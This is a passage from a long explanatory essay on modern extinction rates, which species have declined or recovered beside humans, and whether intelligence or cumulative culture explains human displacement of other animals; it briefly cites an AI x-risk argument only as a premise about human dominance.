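| Mammals | 21 | 1.6% |
| Amphibians | 1 | 0.18% |
| Ray-finned fish | 4 | 0.08% |
| Arthropods, such as insects and spiders | 11 | 0.32% of those assessed |
| Plants | 12 | 0.17% of those assessed |

They argue that a mass extinction should affect life widely, whereas these losses fall mostly on island and freshwater groups, which have relatively few species. About 76% of the lost genera lived only on islands, compared with about 20% of all plant and animal species. Most of the other lost genera lived in fresh water.

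The two papers largely agree on the numbers for mammals and birds and differ mainly in how they interpret them. Ceballos and Ehrlich compare the numbers with a very low background rate, while Wiens and Saban compare them with the total number of genera. Genus extinctions may be concentrated in birds and mammals partly because of how biologists group species into genera. Bird and mammal genera have fewer than five species on average, whereas amphibian genera have more than 14, so the same number of species extinctions is likely to eliminate more genera among birds or mammals than among amphibians.

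Both papers count two orders of birds as having gone extinct since 1500. Ceballos and Ehrlich identify them as the elephant birds of Madagascar and the moa of New Zealand. But Svenning and colleagues date those losses to about 1,000 and 600 years ago, both before 1500.

### Did extinctions peak a century ago?

Ceballos and Ehrlich describe the loss of genera as rapidly accelerating. Wiens and Saban reply that they looked only at the running total, which can't fall even if extinctions become rarer. When Wiens and Saban counted the losses in each decade, they found the most in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and a general decline since. The twentieth century still has the most losses of any century, which is compatible with a peak early in that century.

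The same researchers found a similar pattern for species in *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025), which covers 912 extinctions over the past 500 years. Extinctions among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago, according to *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025). Mongabay reports that nearly two thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and that Hawaii accounts for almost a quarter of the island losses. On continents, three quarters of the extinctions were in rivers and lakes.

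Extinctions can slow without species becoming safer. Many island species had no defence against the rats, pigs and goats that people brought, and once the most vulnerable are gone, the rest die out more slowly even if the pressure stays the same. Conservation has also saved some mammals and birds. Most threatened species today live on the mainland, where the main threat is habitat loss, and the study found that a group's past extinctions are a poor guide to how threatened it is now. Both make it harder to extrapolate from the past in either direction.

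In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos calls the dispute semantic, and he and Ehrlich repeat the argument they made with Dirzo that the loss of populations matters more. That may be true, but it does not support the claim that the extinction of genera is accelerating. Wiens thinks climate change could still drive 30% or 40% of all species extinct in the next hundred years, which he would call devastating but not a mass extinction.

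### Delays in declaring a species extinct

Some of the apparent slowdown could come from IUCN's strict standard of proof for extinction. The standard is strict partly because governments may stop protecting a species that IUCN declares extinct, even if it is still alive. Biologists call this mistake the Romeo error.

The last reliable sighting of the Eskimo curlew, a North American wading bird, was in 1963. Cowie and colleagues note that IUCN still listed it as critically endangered almost 60 years later. In 2020, IUCN's Red List counted 882 species as extinct and tagged another 986 species and other groups as "possibly extinct". If all 986 are gone, the true number of extinctions is more than twice the official count.

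These delays mainly affect recent decades, because species that disappeared long ago have had more time to be listed. Wiens and Saban tested the effect of the delays by adding 37 possibly extinct genera. The 1870s, 1890s and 1900s remained the worst decades, although losses in some decades between the 1960s and 2000s looked fairly high. Since the decline spans more than a century, delays probably explain only part of it.

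### Extinctions that nobody recorded

Invertebrates make up at least 95% of known animal species, but by 2020 assessors had evaluated only 1.6% of them. Cowie and colleagues tried to correct for this using molluscs, because dead snails leave shells that show which species once lived in a place. They extrapolated, "boldly" in their word, that 150,000 to 260,000 of the 2 million known species (7.5% to 13%) have died out since about 1500.

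The table shows how much the method matters, using a period of 500 years.

| Method | Extinctions | Species | Rate (E/MSY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red List extinctions among all known species | 882 | 2,000,000 | 0.9 |
| Red List extinctions among assessed species | 882 | 120,372 | 15 |
| Cowie and colleagues, low estimate | 150,000 | 2,000,000 | 150 |
| Cowie and colleagues, high estimate | 260,000 | 2,000,000 | 260 |

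The rate in the first row is below the mammal background rate, but it counts every unassessed species as confirmed alive. It is therefore not good evidence that nothing unusual is happening.

The last two rows have the opposite weakness, because land snails may be unusually vulnerable. *Extinction accounts*, a study of tree snails in French Polynesia, reports that one family of island snails has lost 94% of its species and another lost 52% within ten years. Insects that can fly between forests may be much harder to wipe out. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* also cites critics who think 260 E/MSY is too high.

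Wiens and Saban suspect that the Red List may even overstate the share of insects that have gone extinct. They found 32 insect genera in which the only species assessed was extinct, although others were alive. This suggests that assessors sometimes choose insects because they are already known to be extinct. Even if the assessed genera were typical, about 139 more insect genera would have died out, which is only 0.16% of those not assessed.

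Neither method can reliably count species that died out before anyone described them. As many as 80% of insect species may still be unnamed. One study that Cowie and colleagues cite, based only on vertebrates, estimates that undescribed species could account for up to 59% of all extinctions, depending on the group and region. The Red List clearly misses many extinctions, but no one knows whether the true number is a few thousand or a few hundred thousand.

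### Extinction debt and the species-area formula

Even a perfect count would leave out the extinction debt, the species that are past saving but not yet gone. Ecologists often estimate it from the habitat that remains. Larger areas usually hold more species, in a pattern that roughly follows a formula:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species, A is the area, and c is the number of species in one unit of area. The exponent z determines how quickly the number of species rises with area, and is often about 0.25.

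Suppose a forest covers 10,000 square kilometres, c is 30 and z is 0.25. The formula gives 30 × 10,000^0.25 = 300 species. If farmers clear 90% of the forest, the remaining 1,000 square kilometres should support 30 × 1,000^0.25 ≈ 169 species. The formula predicts 131 extinctions, or 44% of the species, if none of them live anywhere else.

The extinctions would happen gradually. Some species would survive in small, isolated groups until a fire, a disease or a run of bad years killed the last ones. If half of the doomed species died out every 50 years, only about 32 would be gone after 20 years. The other 99 would be the extinction debt. A survey then would find that the forest had lost 11% of its species, a quarter of the eventual loss. People could still save some of the remaining 99 by letting the forest grow back.

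The predicted loss depends heavily on z. For the same clearance, it is 29% when z is 0.15 and 55% when z is 0.35.

Critics say the formula predicts too many extinctions. The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argue that a curve based on finding species as the surveyed area grows can't simply be reversed to predict extinctions as habitat shrinks. Suppose a beetle lives in three of a forest's ten valleys. A biologist surveying one valley after another records the beetle on reaching the first of the three, but farmers would have to clear all three to wipe it out. Because the area needed to find a species is usually smaller than the area that must be destroyed to eliminate it, the curve overestimates how many species will die out immediately when habitat disappears.

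This is a strong objection to using the formula to estimate immediate losses, but a weaker one for eventual losses. The beetle may survive the clearing of two valleys and then die out because the population in the third is too small. The formula also ignores that some forest species can live on farmland, which reduces the losses, and that hunting and the breaking up of habitat can increase them.

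Extinction debt also makes the formula hard to test. If a forest has lost fewer species than predicted, the formula may be wrong, or the remaining predicted extinctions may not have happened yet. The best evidence would come from places where people cleared the land long ago, so that the doomed species have had time to die out. Ceballos and colleagues avoided the method partly because critics had used it to accuse scientists of alarmism. Cowie and colleagues accept that it has many problems, but note that even the lower estimates imply significant losses.

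Researchers can also estimate future losses without using area. Dirzo and colleagues cite a model of how bird species move between the Red List's risk categories. The model puts the "effective" extinction rate of birds at six times the rate observed since 1500, because many species are moving towards extinction but haven't reached it.

### Marine mammals: 2% of species, 70% of the weight

Since the 1850s, the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, but only about 2% of their species have gone extinct. An extinction count can therefore reveal little about the loss of animals.

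In a group of about 120 species, a 2% loss is only two or three extinctions. Over 175 years, that is a rate of about 114 E/MSY, 57 times the mammal background rate of 2. Losing a small share of species can therefore mean a large multiple of the background rate. With so few extinctions, one more or fewer would change that multiple by a third or more.

Blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales account for most of the lost weight, but all four species survive, so they add nothing to the extinction count. If whalers had killed all of them, the share of marine mammal species lost would have risen only from about 2% to about 5%, and the share of weight lost from about 70% to 86%.

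## Which species vanished, survived, recovered or spread

Some animals have fared far worse than others alongside humans. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early 19th century and died out in 1914, while white-tailed deer are about as common in North America as they were before Europeans colonised it. The outcomes fall into five broad groups.

| Outcome | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
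| Extinct | Passenger pigeon | From billions to none in about a century |
| Reduced to remnants | Western chimpanzee | Down 80% between 1990 and 2014 |
| Recovered under protection | Tiger | From about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025 |
| Spread beside humans | White-tailed deer | Back to about 45 million |
| Domesticated | Cattle, pigs and other domesticated mammals | From about 150 to 680 Mt since 1850 |

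The kinds overlap. Tigers have recovered since 2010, for example, but compared with their numbers a few centuries ago they are still a remnant.

### Extinct species

American hunters killed passenger pigeons in huge numbers to sell as meat, and settlers cleared much of the forest where the birds nested. The pigeons bred in enormous colonies that were easy to find, so their numbers did little to protect them.

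Most extinctions attract less attention. The slender-billed curlew, a migratory shorebird, was last seen in Morocco in 1995, but IUCN listed it as extinct only 30 years later, in *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). The same update added to the extinct list the Christmas Island shrew and three Australian bandicoots that assessors had never evaluated.

### Gorillas and chimpanzees

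Gorillas and chimpanzees are among humans' closest living relatives. Killing them is illegal everywhere they live, but most populations with known trends are shrinking.

Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) report the largest survey in *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*. Field teams counted the nests that apes build each night at 59 sites in western equatorial Africa, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate ape numbers between the sites. The table combines their results with estimates from four other sources. The mountain gorilla count comes from Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), and the estimate for Grauer's gorilla, an eastern lowland subspecies, comes from WCS's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas*. The western chimpanzee figures come from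 *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, and the figures for the last two subspecies come from *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park*.

| Subspecies | Estimated number | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 361,900 in 2013 | Down 19% from 2005 to 2013 |
| Grauer's gorilla | 6,800 | Down about 60% since the 1990s |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | Up from under 620 in the 1980s |
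| Central chimpanzee | 128,800 in 2013 | No clear change from 2005 to 2013 |
| Western chimpanzee | 52,800 | Down 80% from 1990 to 2014 |
| Eastern chimpanzee | 181,000 to 256,000 | Not given |
| Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee | 6,000 to 9,000 | Not given |

These estimates add up to between 740,000 and 820,000 animals, or about one for every 10,000 people. The western lowland gorilla population was shrinking by 2.7% a year. If that rate has continued since 2013, about 250,000 of these gorillas are left today.

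The total for chimpanzees is less certain than the table suggests. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of the diseases that apes catch from people, gives a range of 172,000 to 300,000, down from about a million around 1900. The subspecies estimates add up to between 369,000 and 447,000. Together, these estimates imply a decline of 55% to 83% since 1900, though the 1900 figure is also rough.

Grauer's gorilla shows how wider survey coverage can look like a recovery. It lives only in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups in mining camps hunted gorillas for food during the civil war. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* estimated that its numbers had fallen from 16,900 before the war to 3,800, a loss of 77%. Researchers later raised the estimate to 6,800 because they had surveyed areas they previously couldn't reach, not because the gorillas had multiplied.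 The new figure reduces the estimated loss to 60%. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) also reports a 60% decline, over 20 years.

### Tigers, turtles and other recoveries

Wild tigers increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025, according to El Espectador's *La nueva fotografía de la biodiversidad global*, which draws on WWF's latest report. Governments expanded protected areas, trained rangers, pursued smugglers and tried to reduce demand for tiger parts.

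Some of this increase may come from better counting. TRT World's *Conservationists* reports that an earlier IUCN reassessment found 40% more tigers than in 2015, which IUCN attributed to improved monitoring, though it thought the population was stable or growing. India accounts for most of the global rise, and its official estimate went from 1,706 in 2010 to 3,682 in 2022. In DW's *Conservation efforts double India's tiger population* (2025), the ecologist Arjun Gopalaswamy says it is hard to tell whether India's tigers have increased, decreased or held steady over two decades, and that other data show their range shrinking.

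Nepal's tiger count rose from 121 in 2009 to 429 in 2026, which is further evidence of a real recovery. IANS's *From 121 in 2009 to 429 in 2026, Nepal witnesses significant increase* (2026) describes a census that used about 1,100 automatic cameras and identified each tiger by its stripes. Better counting is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

WWF puts the decline in tigers up to 2010 at 97%, which implies that there were once more than 100,000. Even the higher global total is only about 5% of that number. News Ghana's *New Assessment Shows Tigers Critically Depleted but Recovery Possible* reports that tigers have disappeared from nine of the 24 areas into which IUCN assessors divided their historical range. Tigers are still declining steeply in Southeast Asia.

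Green turtles have increased by about 28% since the 1970s, and in 2025 IUCN moved them from Endangered to Least Concern, its category for species at low risk of extinction. People protected nesting females and their eggs, restricted trade, and fitted fishing nets with devices that let turtles escape. Some populations are nearly as large as they were before commercial hunting, but the species as a whole is still far less numerous than it was before European colonisation.

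The mountain gorilla is the only ape in the table with a measured increase. According to Senckenberg, a German natural history society, its recovery took decades of park management, veterinary care and cooperation between countries, and IUCN still classes it as "Largely Depleted". A new census, not yet published in full, suggests further growth. Mountain gorillas make up only about 0.3% of all gorillas, so their recovery hardly affects the total.

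Wolves have returned to many parts of Europe where people had wiped them out. Many European countries now struggle with attacks on livestock, according to *Tigers in the Neighbourhood*, an Aarhus University article on India's tigers. Whales have also partly recovered since the moratorium on whaling.

### Animals that spread beside humans

White-tailed deer, wild boar and rats do well in landscapes that people have changed. Deer feed along the edges of woods and fields, boar eat crops, and rats live on stored food and waste. All three breed quickly for their size and eat many kinds of food. Deer and boar have also benefited from the loss of wolves.

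Hunting can help small animals in a similar way. *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* (Ripple, Abernethy and colleagues, 2016) describes places where rodents multiplied after hunters removed the large plant-eaters that competed with them for food. The number of animals in a forest can therefore rise even as their total weight falls by more than half.

### What predicts the outcome

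Ripple and colleagues found 301 threatened land mammal species on the Red List with hunting as a primary threat, or about 7% of the land mammals that IUCN had assessed. Among species heavier than 1,000 kg, the share was close to 60%.

Large animals were also the most likely to disappear in the prehistoric extinctions. But very few living land mammals weigh over a tonne, so one species more or less would noticeably change the 60%. Large animals also tend to breed slowly, and the study doesn't separate the effects of size and slow breeding. Both probably contribute, because hunters also prefer large animals, which provide more meat.

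People hunt 285 of the 301 species for meat, 67 for medicine, 46 for the pet trade and 36 for ornaments, many of them for more than one purpose. Only eight of the 301 live in rich countries. Ripple and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people there had already wiped out many large mammals in prehistoric times.

Forest loss also affects 184 of the same species, or 61%, and expanding farms affect 152, or about half. Farmers and loggers destroy habitat and also build roads that hunters use to enter the forest, so it is hard to say how much of a decline is due to habitat loss and how much to hunting. Living on an island is another strong predictor of extinction, since most of the genera lost since 1500 lived only on islands.

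Laws alone predict little, since every great ape already has full legal protection. Enforcement seems to matter much more. Strindberg and colleagues found that the presence of guards was the best predictor of how many gorillas lived in a place. Guards covered 23% of the apes' range, but 41% of the gorillas and 34% of the chimpanzees lived there. Guarded land therefore held about 2.3 times as many gorillas and 1.7 times as many chimpanzees per square kilometre as unguarded land.

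Gorillas were scarcer closer to roads where there were no guards, as we would expect if poachers travel by road. Where there were guards, gorillas were somewhat more common closer to roads.

For chimpanzees, the best predictor was whether local people had a taboo against eating them. Both apes were also scarcer where Ebola had broken out in the previous 20 years.

These are correlations, and in some of them the causation could run the other way. Governments and conservation groups may send guards to forests that already have many gorillas. The finding on taboos depends on only about six of the 59 sites, the ones where most people avoided chimpanzee meat. Still, the reversed effect of roads is hard to explain unless guards deter poachers.

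### Which causes do the most damage

Habitat loss and hunting have done the most harm to wildlife in recent decades, according to Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*. They screened more than 45,000 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two causes of loss, because counting every study of each cause would have favoured the causes that scientists study most.

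The method ranks causes by comparing them in pairs. If a study found that clearing land had harmed a region's birds more than hunting had, that counted as a win for land use over exploitation. The researchers combined the wins into a score from 0 to 4 for each cause, then repeatedly resampled the studies to check whether the gaps between scores could be due to chance.

Down To Earth's *Global wildlife populations decline by 73%, but India records conservation gains* (2026) gives a newer ranking of threats from WWF's latest report, based on how often researchers reported each one for the populations in the Living Planet Index.

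| Rank | By measured effect, Jaureguiberry and colleagues | By frequency of reports, WWF 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes in land and sea use | Habitat loss and degradation |
| 2 | Direct exploitation, such as hunting and fishing | Overexploitation |
| 3 | Pollution | Climate change |
| 4 | Climate change | Pollution |
| 5 | Invasive species | Invasive species |
| 6 | Not included | Disease |

Land use and exploitation are the top two causes in both rankings, but their order is uncertain. Jaureguiberry and colleagues found no significant difference between the two overall, though both were significantly ahead of climate change and invasive species. Climate change may rank higher in the WWF list because researchers look for it more often, or because it has worsened since the earlier studies.

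The ranking also depends on where and what researchers measure. On land, land use clearly ranks first. At sea, exploitation ranks first and climate change second. In fresh water, pollution ranks second. Climate change ranks last as a cause of shrinking populations but first as a cause of changes in which species live together. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking.

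Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter*, argue that ranking threats is of little use to conservation and may mislead governments. Their warning is fair for anyone managing a particular forest or species, because its main threat may be low in the global ranking. A review of chemical pollution, *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, adds that the global ranking probably understates pollution because the combined effect of many chemicals is hard to measure.

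The main limitation for the longer history of displacement is that half of the studies tracking changes over time began in 1983 or later, after whalers and ivory hunters had done most of their damage. A ranking that went back to 1850 might well put exploitation first for large mammals.

### Are domesticated animals a success?

Domesticated animals are the most successful large animals on Earth by number and weight. Cattle live on every continent except Antarctica. But people decide where most of these animals live, which of them breed, what they eat and when they die.

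If ranchers captured the last thousand members of the hypothetical herd from the first section and bred them into ten million farm animals, the species could be more numerous, weigh more in total and occupy a larger area than before humans arrived. The Red List would still class it as Extinct in the Wild, because every animal would be in captivity.

One reading is that domestication is a success for the animals' lineages. People fed animals with useful traits, protected them from predators and carried them around the world. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox that died out in Poland in 1627. There are now more than a billion cattle, while most large wild mammals have declined. Life in the wild is also hard, and many animals die young of hunger, disease or predation.

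The other reading is that a large population is weak evidence of how its members fare. Chickens raised for meat could live for years, but farmers usually slaughter them at about six weeks old and keep many of them in crowded sheds. The population also lasts only as long as people want the animals. Farmers stopped breeding most working horses when tractors replaced them.

Both readings are right, but about different outcomes. Cattle and chickens have done extremely well in terms of the survival of their lineages and their share of the world's food. Their numbers are no evidence that the animals keep control of their own lives or live well. Anyone counting how species have fared beside humans therefore has to state which of these outcomes they are measuring.

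### Did the recoveries require sacrifice?

In each recovery, people greatly reduced the killing while enough animals remained to breed and still had somewhere to live. The reasons people did so are harder to establish. They may have needed the animals and their land less, or they may have chosen to leave them alone even though it meant a real sacrifice.

There is some evidence that tigers recovered because people needed their habitat less. Nepal's forest cover grew from 29% of the country in 1994 to more than 46% in 2022, so its tigers recovered while their potential habitat was expanding. In India, *Tiger recovery amid people and poverty* (Jhala, 2025) found that the area with tigers had grown by 30%, to about 138,200 square kilometres. Tigers were missing mainly from places with armed conflict, poverty or extensive changes in land use. According to Aarhus University, people in very poor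 areas often depend on the forest for food and firewood, which brings them into conflict with tigers.

However, wealth doesn't always help tigers. Jhala told the BBC that development can be a "double-edged sword", and BBC's *'Key lessons' for conservation as India's tiger population doubles in a decade* reports that both poverty and intensive urbanisation hold tigers back. Many of the poor districts without tigers also have a history of hunting for meat, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference is due to poverty itself.

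India's tigers recovered even though they share nearly half of their range with about 60 million people. They kill between 56 and 100 people a year, depending on the source, and the government compensates bereaved families and farmers who lose cattle. The mountain gorilla's recovery, which continued through war and the Rwandan genocide, also involved enormous spending and loss of human life, according to the Guardian's *Gorillas on the Rise*.

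Many programmes reduced the sacrifice by making live animals worth more to local people. Communities near Uganda's gorillas receive a share of tourism income, and an official at the tourism ministry told Xinhua that this makes residents less likely to see gorillas as a threat. Such payments work best for animals that tourists will travel to see, because a rare shrew or snail brings in no comparable income.

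The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. People accepted real losses, but recoveries were more likely where a stable government could enforce the rules and compensate people for some of those losses. WWF makes the stronger claim that wildlife has come back where people have done conservation work. Roughly half of monitored populations are stable or growing, but this is weak evidence for WWF's claim because some of them, like many deer, may have grown without help. Grauer's gorillas have also continued to decline despite some local conservation successes.

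Recoveries seem to be uncommon among heavily hunted mammals. Of the 270 species whose Red List categories Ripple and colleagues could compare between 1996 and about 2008, 63 had moved closer to extinction and only one had improved. This comparison understates recovery because the researchers started from species that were still threatened, which excluded any that had recovered enough to come off the threatened list.

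The recovered species also depend on continued protection. According to the IUCN assessment that News Ghana describes, conservation has kept tigers alive in up to seven areas where they would otherwise have died out, and they could disappear from up to eight more if conservation stopped.

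## Whether greater capability explains the displacement

People usually attribute humans' displacement of so many animals to intelligence. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page on arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence, takes as a premise that humans control the world, and can even drive other species extinct, primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities. On this view, when people and animals want the same land, people usually get it because they are cleverer.

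The word "primarily" makes this a strong claim, because it means intelligence must matter more than the other things that set humans apart, such as inherited knowledge, cooperation, population size, farming and the use of fossil fuels. The claim is also vague about which abilities count. AI Impacts lists the objection that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but doesn't dominate anyone.

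### How intelligence gets past an animal's defences

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, explains how intelligence could give humans such an advantage. Almost everything animals eat, except fruit, is part of another living thing, so prey evolve speed, armour or poison, and predators evolve ways to overcome these defences. Both sides normally need many generations to change. People can devise a new trap or weapon within a lifetime, but their prey can respond only by evolving. Pinker connects this advantage to the prehistoric extinctions of large animals.

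He illustrates it with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, fill it with smoke and block the other exits. On one hunt they dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the tunnel ran. They dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt. The vine may have been one man's idea, but the hunt also relied on teamwork and on techniques passed down by earlier generations.

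The spread of humans across the world is further evidence of their unusual abilities. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, note that humans live across a wider area than any other land vertebrate. People who had left tropical Africa reached the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. They survived there mainly through clothing, shelter and local knowledge rather than genetic change.

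However, humans are a single case, and they combine several unusual traits. They have free hands, eat meat, live in groups and use language. Pinker accepts that humans are too unusual for a statistical test across species to show which trait mattered most.

### Hominins and the carnivores of East Africa

Researchers can instead look for changes over time within the human lineage. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) tested whether carnivores died out faster as the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) grew. Average brain volume rose from less than 500 to around 1,500 cubic centimetres over the period studied, roughly the last four million years.

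The researchers used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species, of which only nine still live in the region. They divided the species at a body weight of 21 kg, because carnivores above that size mostly depend on a few large kills. They then estimated the extinction rate over time with a statistical model that allowed for gaps in the fossil record. Finally, they checked whether the rate followed temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or hominin brain size.

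The extinction rate rose sharply for large carnivores but stayed constant for small ones. Of the five measures, only brain size and forest cover fitted the rise well. But forests shrank as brains grew, and either trend predicts 87% of the variation in the other, so the fossils alone can't show which was responsible.

To separate the two, Faurby and colleagues divided present-day Africa into cells of about 9,000 square kilometres and measured how the share of carnivore species above 21 kg varied with climate, forest cover and human influence. If the same relationships with climate and forest held in the past, the share of large carnivores should have barely changed over four million years, but in the fossil record it fell steadily. They also looked at North America, which had no hominins for almost all of that time. Large species made up 34% to 37% of its carnivore species before the ice ages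 and 42% to 43% during them, even though forests were shrinking worldwide.

This is reasonable evidence against forest loss as the cause, but weaker evidence that intelligence was the cause. Anything else that changed steadily in East Africa over four million years could fit the extinctions as well as brain size does. The modern comparison also depends on the method. Neighbouring cells tend to have similar animals, and when the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect of human influence shrank by about two thirds and that of forest cover changed direction.

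A 2018 study by Faith and colleagues found no evidence that ancient hominins caused the decline of Africa's largest plant-eaters. That decline is another possible explanation for the loss of sabre-toothed cats, if the cats depended on very large prey. Faurby and colleagues reply that the cats' anatomy and chemical traces in bones suggest a diet of medium-sized animals. Faurby also worked on two of the studies that attributed the later megafauna extinctions to humans, so the research on the cats is not wholly independent of that work.

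Even if hominins were responsible, they may not have outsmarted their competitors in a direct contest. Faurby and colleagues think hominins first harmed large carnivores by taking their carcasses, perhaps driving the carnivores off with thorny branches. Cleverer hominins could also eat more kinds of food, so more of them could live in the same area. Together they might have taken a lot of meat even if each ate little. American black bears, for example, eat mostly plants but are so numerous that they are in some respects the most important mammalian predators.

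The timing fits poorly with a theory based on a large gap in intelligence. A model in which brain size mattered throughout the four million years fitted somewhat better than models in which its effect began later. Hominins may therefore have begun to harm large carnivores when their brains were only about a third of their later size, and before they made stone tools, the earliest known of which are about 3.3 million years old. The statistical support for such an early start is moderate at best.

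### Clever animals that do not dominate

If intelligence generally led to dominance, other clever animals should dominate the less clever ones around them. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Chimpanzees are also far cleverer than mice, but the survival of mice has never depended on what chimpanzees do.

Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test of whether greater capability leads to displacement than elephants and moths, which hardly compete. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, do not radically reshape their surroundings, and fairly often die when they meet these predators. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it.

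One reply is that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold. One commenter on the post suggests that the threshold is the ability to make better weapons than other animals' natural ones, and another suggests shelter and stored food. This would explain why chimpanzees do not dominate leopards, but it is hard to test because only one living species has crossed the proposed threshold. It also changes the claim, because if only the threshold matters, being somewhat cleverer than another species is no reason to expect dominance over it.

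### Modern brains long before most of the losses

*Homo sapiens* appeared at least 200,000 years ago, but Australia lost its large mammals only 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, and the Americas lost theirs later still. People with brains about as large as ours therefore lived for well over 100,000 years before most of the damage occurred. A related puzzle in archaeology is the long delay between the first anatomically modern humans and clear signs of modern behaviour. *From hominins to humans*, published by Inhabiting the Anthropocene, lists a 2011 paper by K. Sterelny on this "major time-lag".

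Intelligence could still have been necessary during that time, with the losses starting once people had better tools or reached new lands. Skulls also show a brain's size better than its organisation, which may have kept changing. But changes in the brain are a poor explanation for the most recent losses. By Our World in Data's rough totals, the combined weight of wild land mammals has fallen about 40 times faster since 1850 than in the previous 10,000 years. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment on the forum post, argues that the rise in human power since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence.

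Farming and fossil energy better explain that acceleration, because they let people clear far more land, feed far more livestock and support a far larger population. But they can't explain the earliest losses, because Australia's large animals were gone tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. They also don't explain why only humans used them. Coal was there for other species too, but people could use it only because they learned how to burn it and build engines.

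Population size alone explains even less of the prehistoric record. About 4 million people lived on Earth 11,000 years ago, when much of the megafauna had already disappeared. North America now has many times that number of white-tailed deer, and they have not displaced other animals on a comparable scale. Human numbers matter a great deal once each person can hunt with weapons or clear a field, and they grew so large mainly because people had learned to produce more food. Population growth is therefore better understood as one way human abilities led to displacement than as a separate cause.

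### Knowledge that no individual could work out

Boyd and colleagues argue that people owe their success mainly to learning from one another. Over generations, people accumulate tools and practices too complex for one person to invent in a lifetime, a process known as cumulative culture.

One of the main examples is the British explorer John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. His ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island, in northern Canada. The crew ran short of food and left on foot, and they all died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

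Franklin's men also suffered from scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, so their deaths don't clearly show how far intelligence goes without local knowledge. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears, and bows and arrows, but could not make them. Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced these tools when they arrived in about 1862. The population, which had been falling, then began to grow.

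A simple model shows why passing on knowledge matters so much. Suppose each generation invents a fixed number of useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total stops growing when new inventions only replace what people forget:

techniques known = inventions per generation ÷ (1 − share passed on)

| Share passed on | Techniques known with 5 inventions per generation | Techniques known with 10 inventions per generation |
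|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | 100 | 200 |

In the model, doubling the number of inventions doubles the knowledge, while raising the share of knowledge passed on from 50% to 95% multiplies it by ten, with no change in inventiveness. The model treats all techniques as equally useful and ignores population size, but it shows how two species with similar individual intelligence could end up with very different powers.

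### Does culture itself depend on intelligence?

Culture can't fully replace intelligence as an explanation, because people need cognitive abilities to invent, teach and copy. Chimpanzees would not have learned to build kayaks even if the Netsilik had tried to teach them. The Arctic cases show that human intelligence is not enough without inherited knowledge. But because they compare people only with other people, they don't show that such knowledge could build up without human intelligence.

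Both sides accept much of this. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and at reasoning about causes and other minds. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a later defence of the cultural account, gives individual intelligence a key role in creating and selecting ideas. It also argues that many people of fairly weak intelligence, working over generations, can produce better solutions than any single genius. Pinker says that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable.

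Researchers still disagree about what copying contributes. One view is that it saves people the effort of working things out for themselves. Boyd and colleagues reply that this saving alone would not make a population better adapted. Copying would spread because it is easier, but as conditions changed, more people would copy behaviour that no longer worked. Eventually the average person would do no better than in a population without copying. Copying helps the whole population if people also improve what they copy, choose successful people to learn from, or work things out for themselves when that is easy.

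People may also copy more faithfully than chimpanzees do. In experiments, an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. Copying everything is a less efficient way to open the box, but it is better for preserving a technique that nobody fully understands. Faithful copying may therefore matter more than problem-solving. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes the view that humans evolved mental capacities specifically for culture as prominent and influential, though researchers still debate it.

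Some problem-solving ability still seems necessary. The modelling study *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* found that social learning did not take hold among agents with too little capacity, because their behaviour gave others nothing reliable to copy. It compares this result with earlier findings that cumulative culture appears only above certain levels of individual problem-solving ability.

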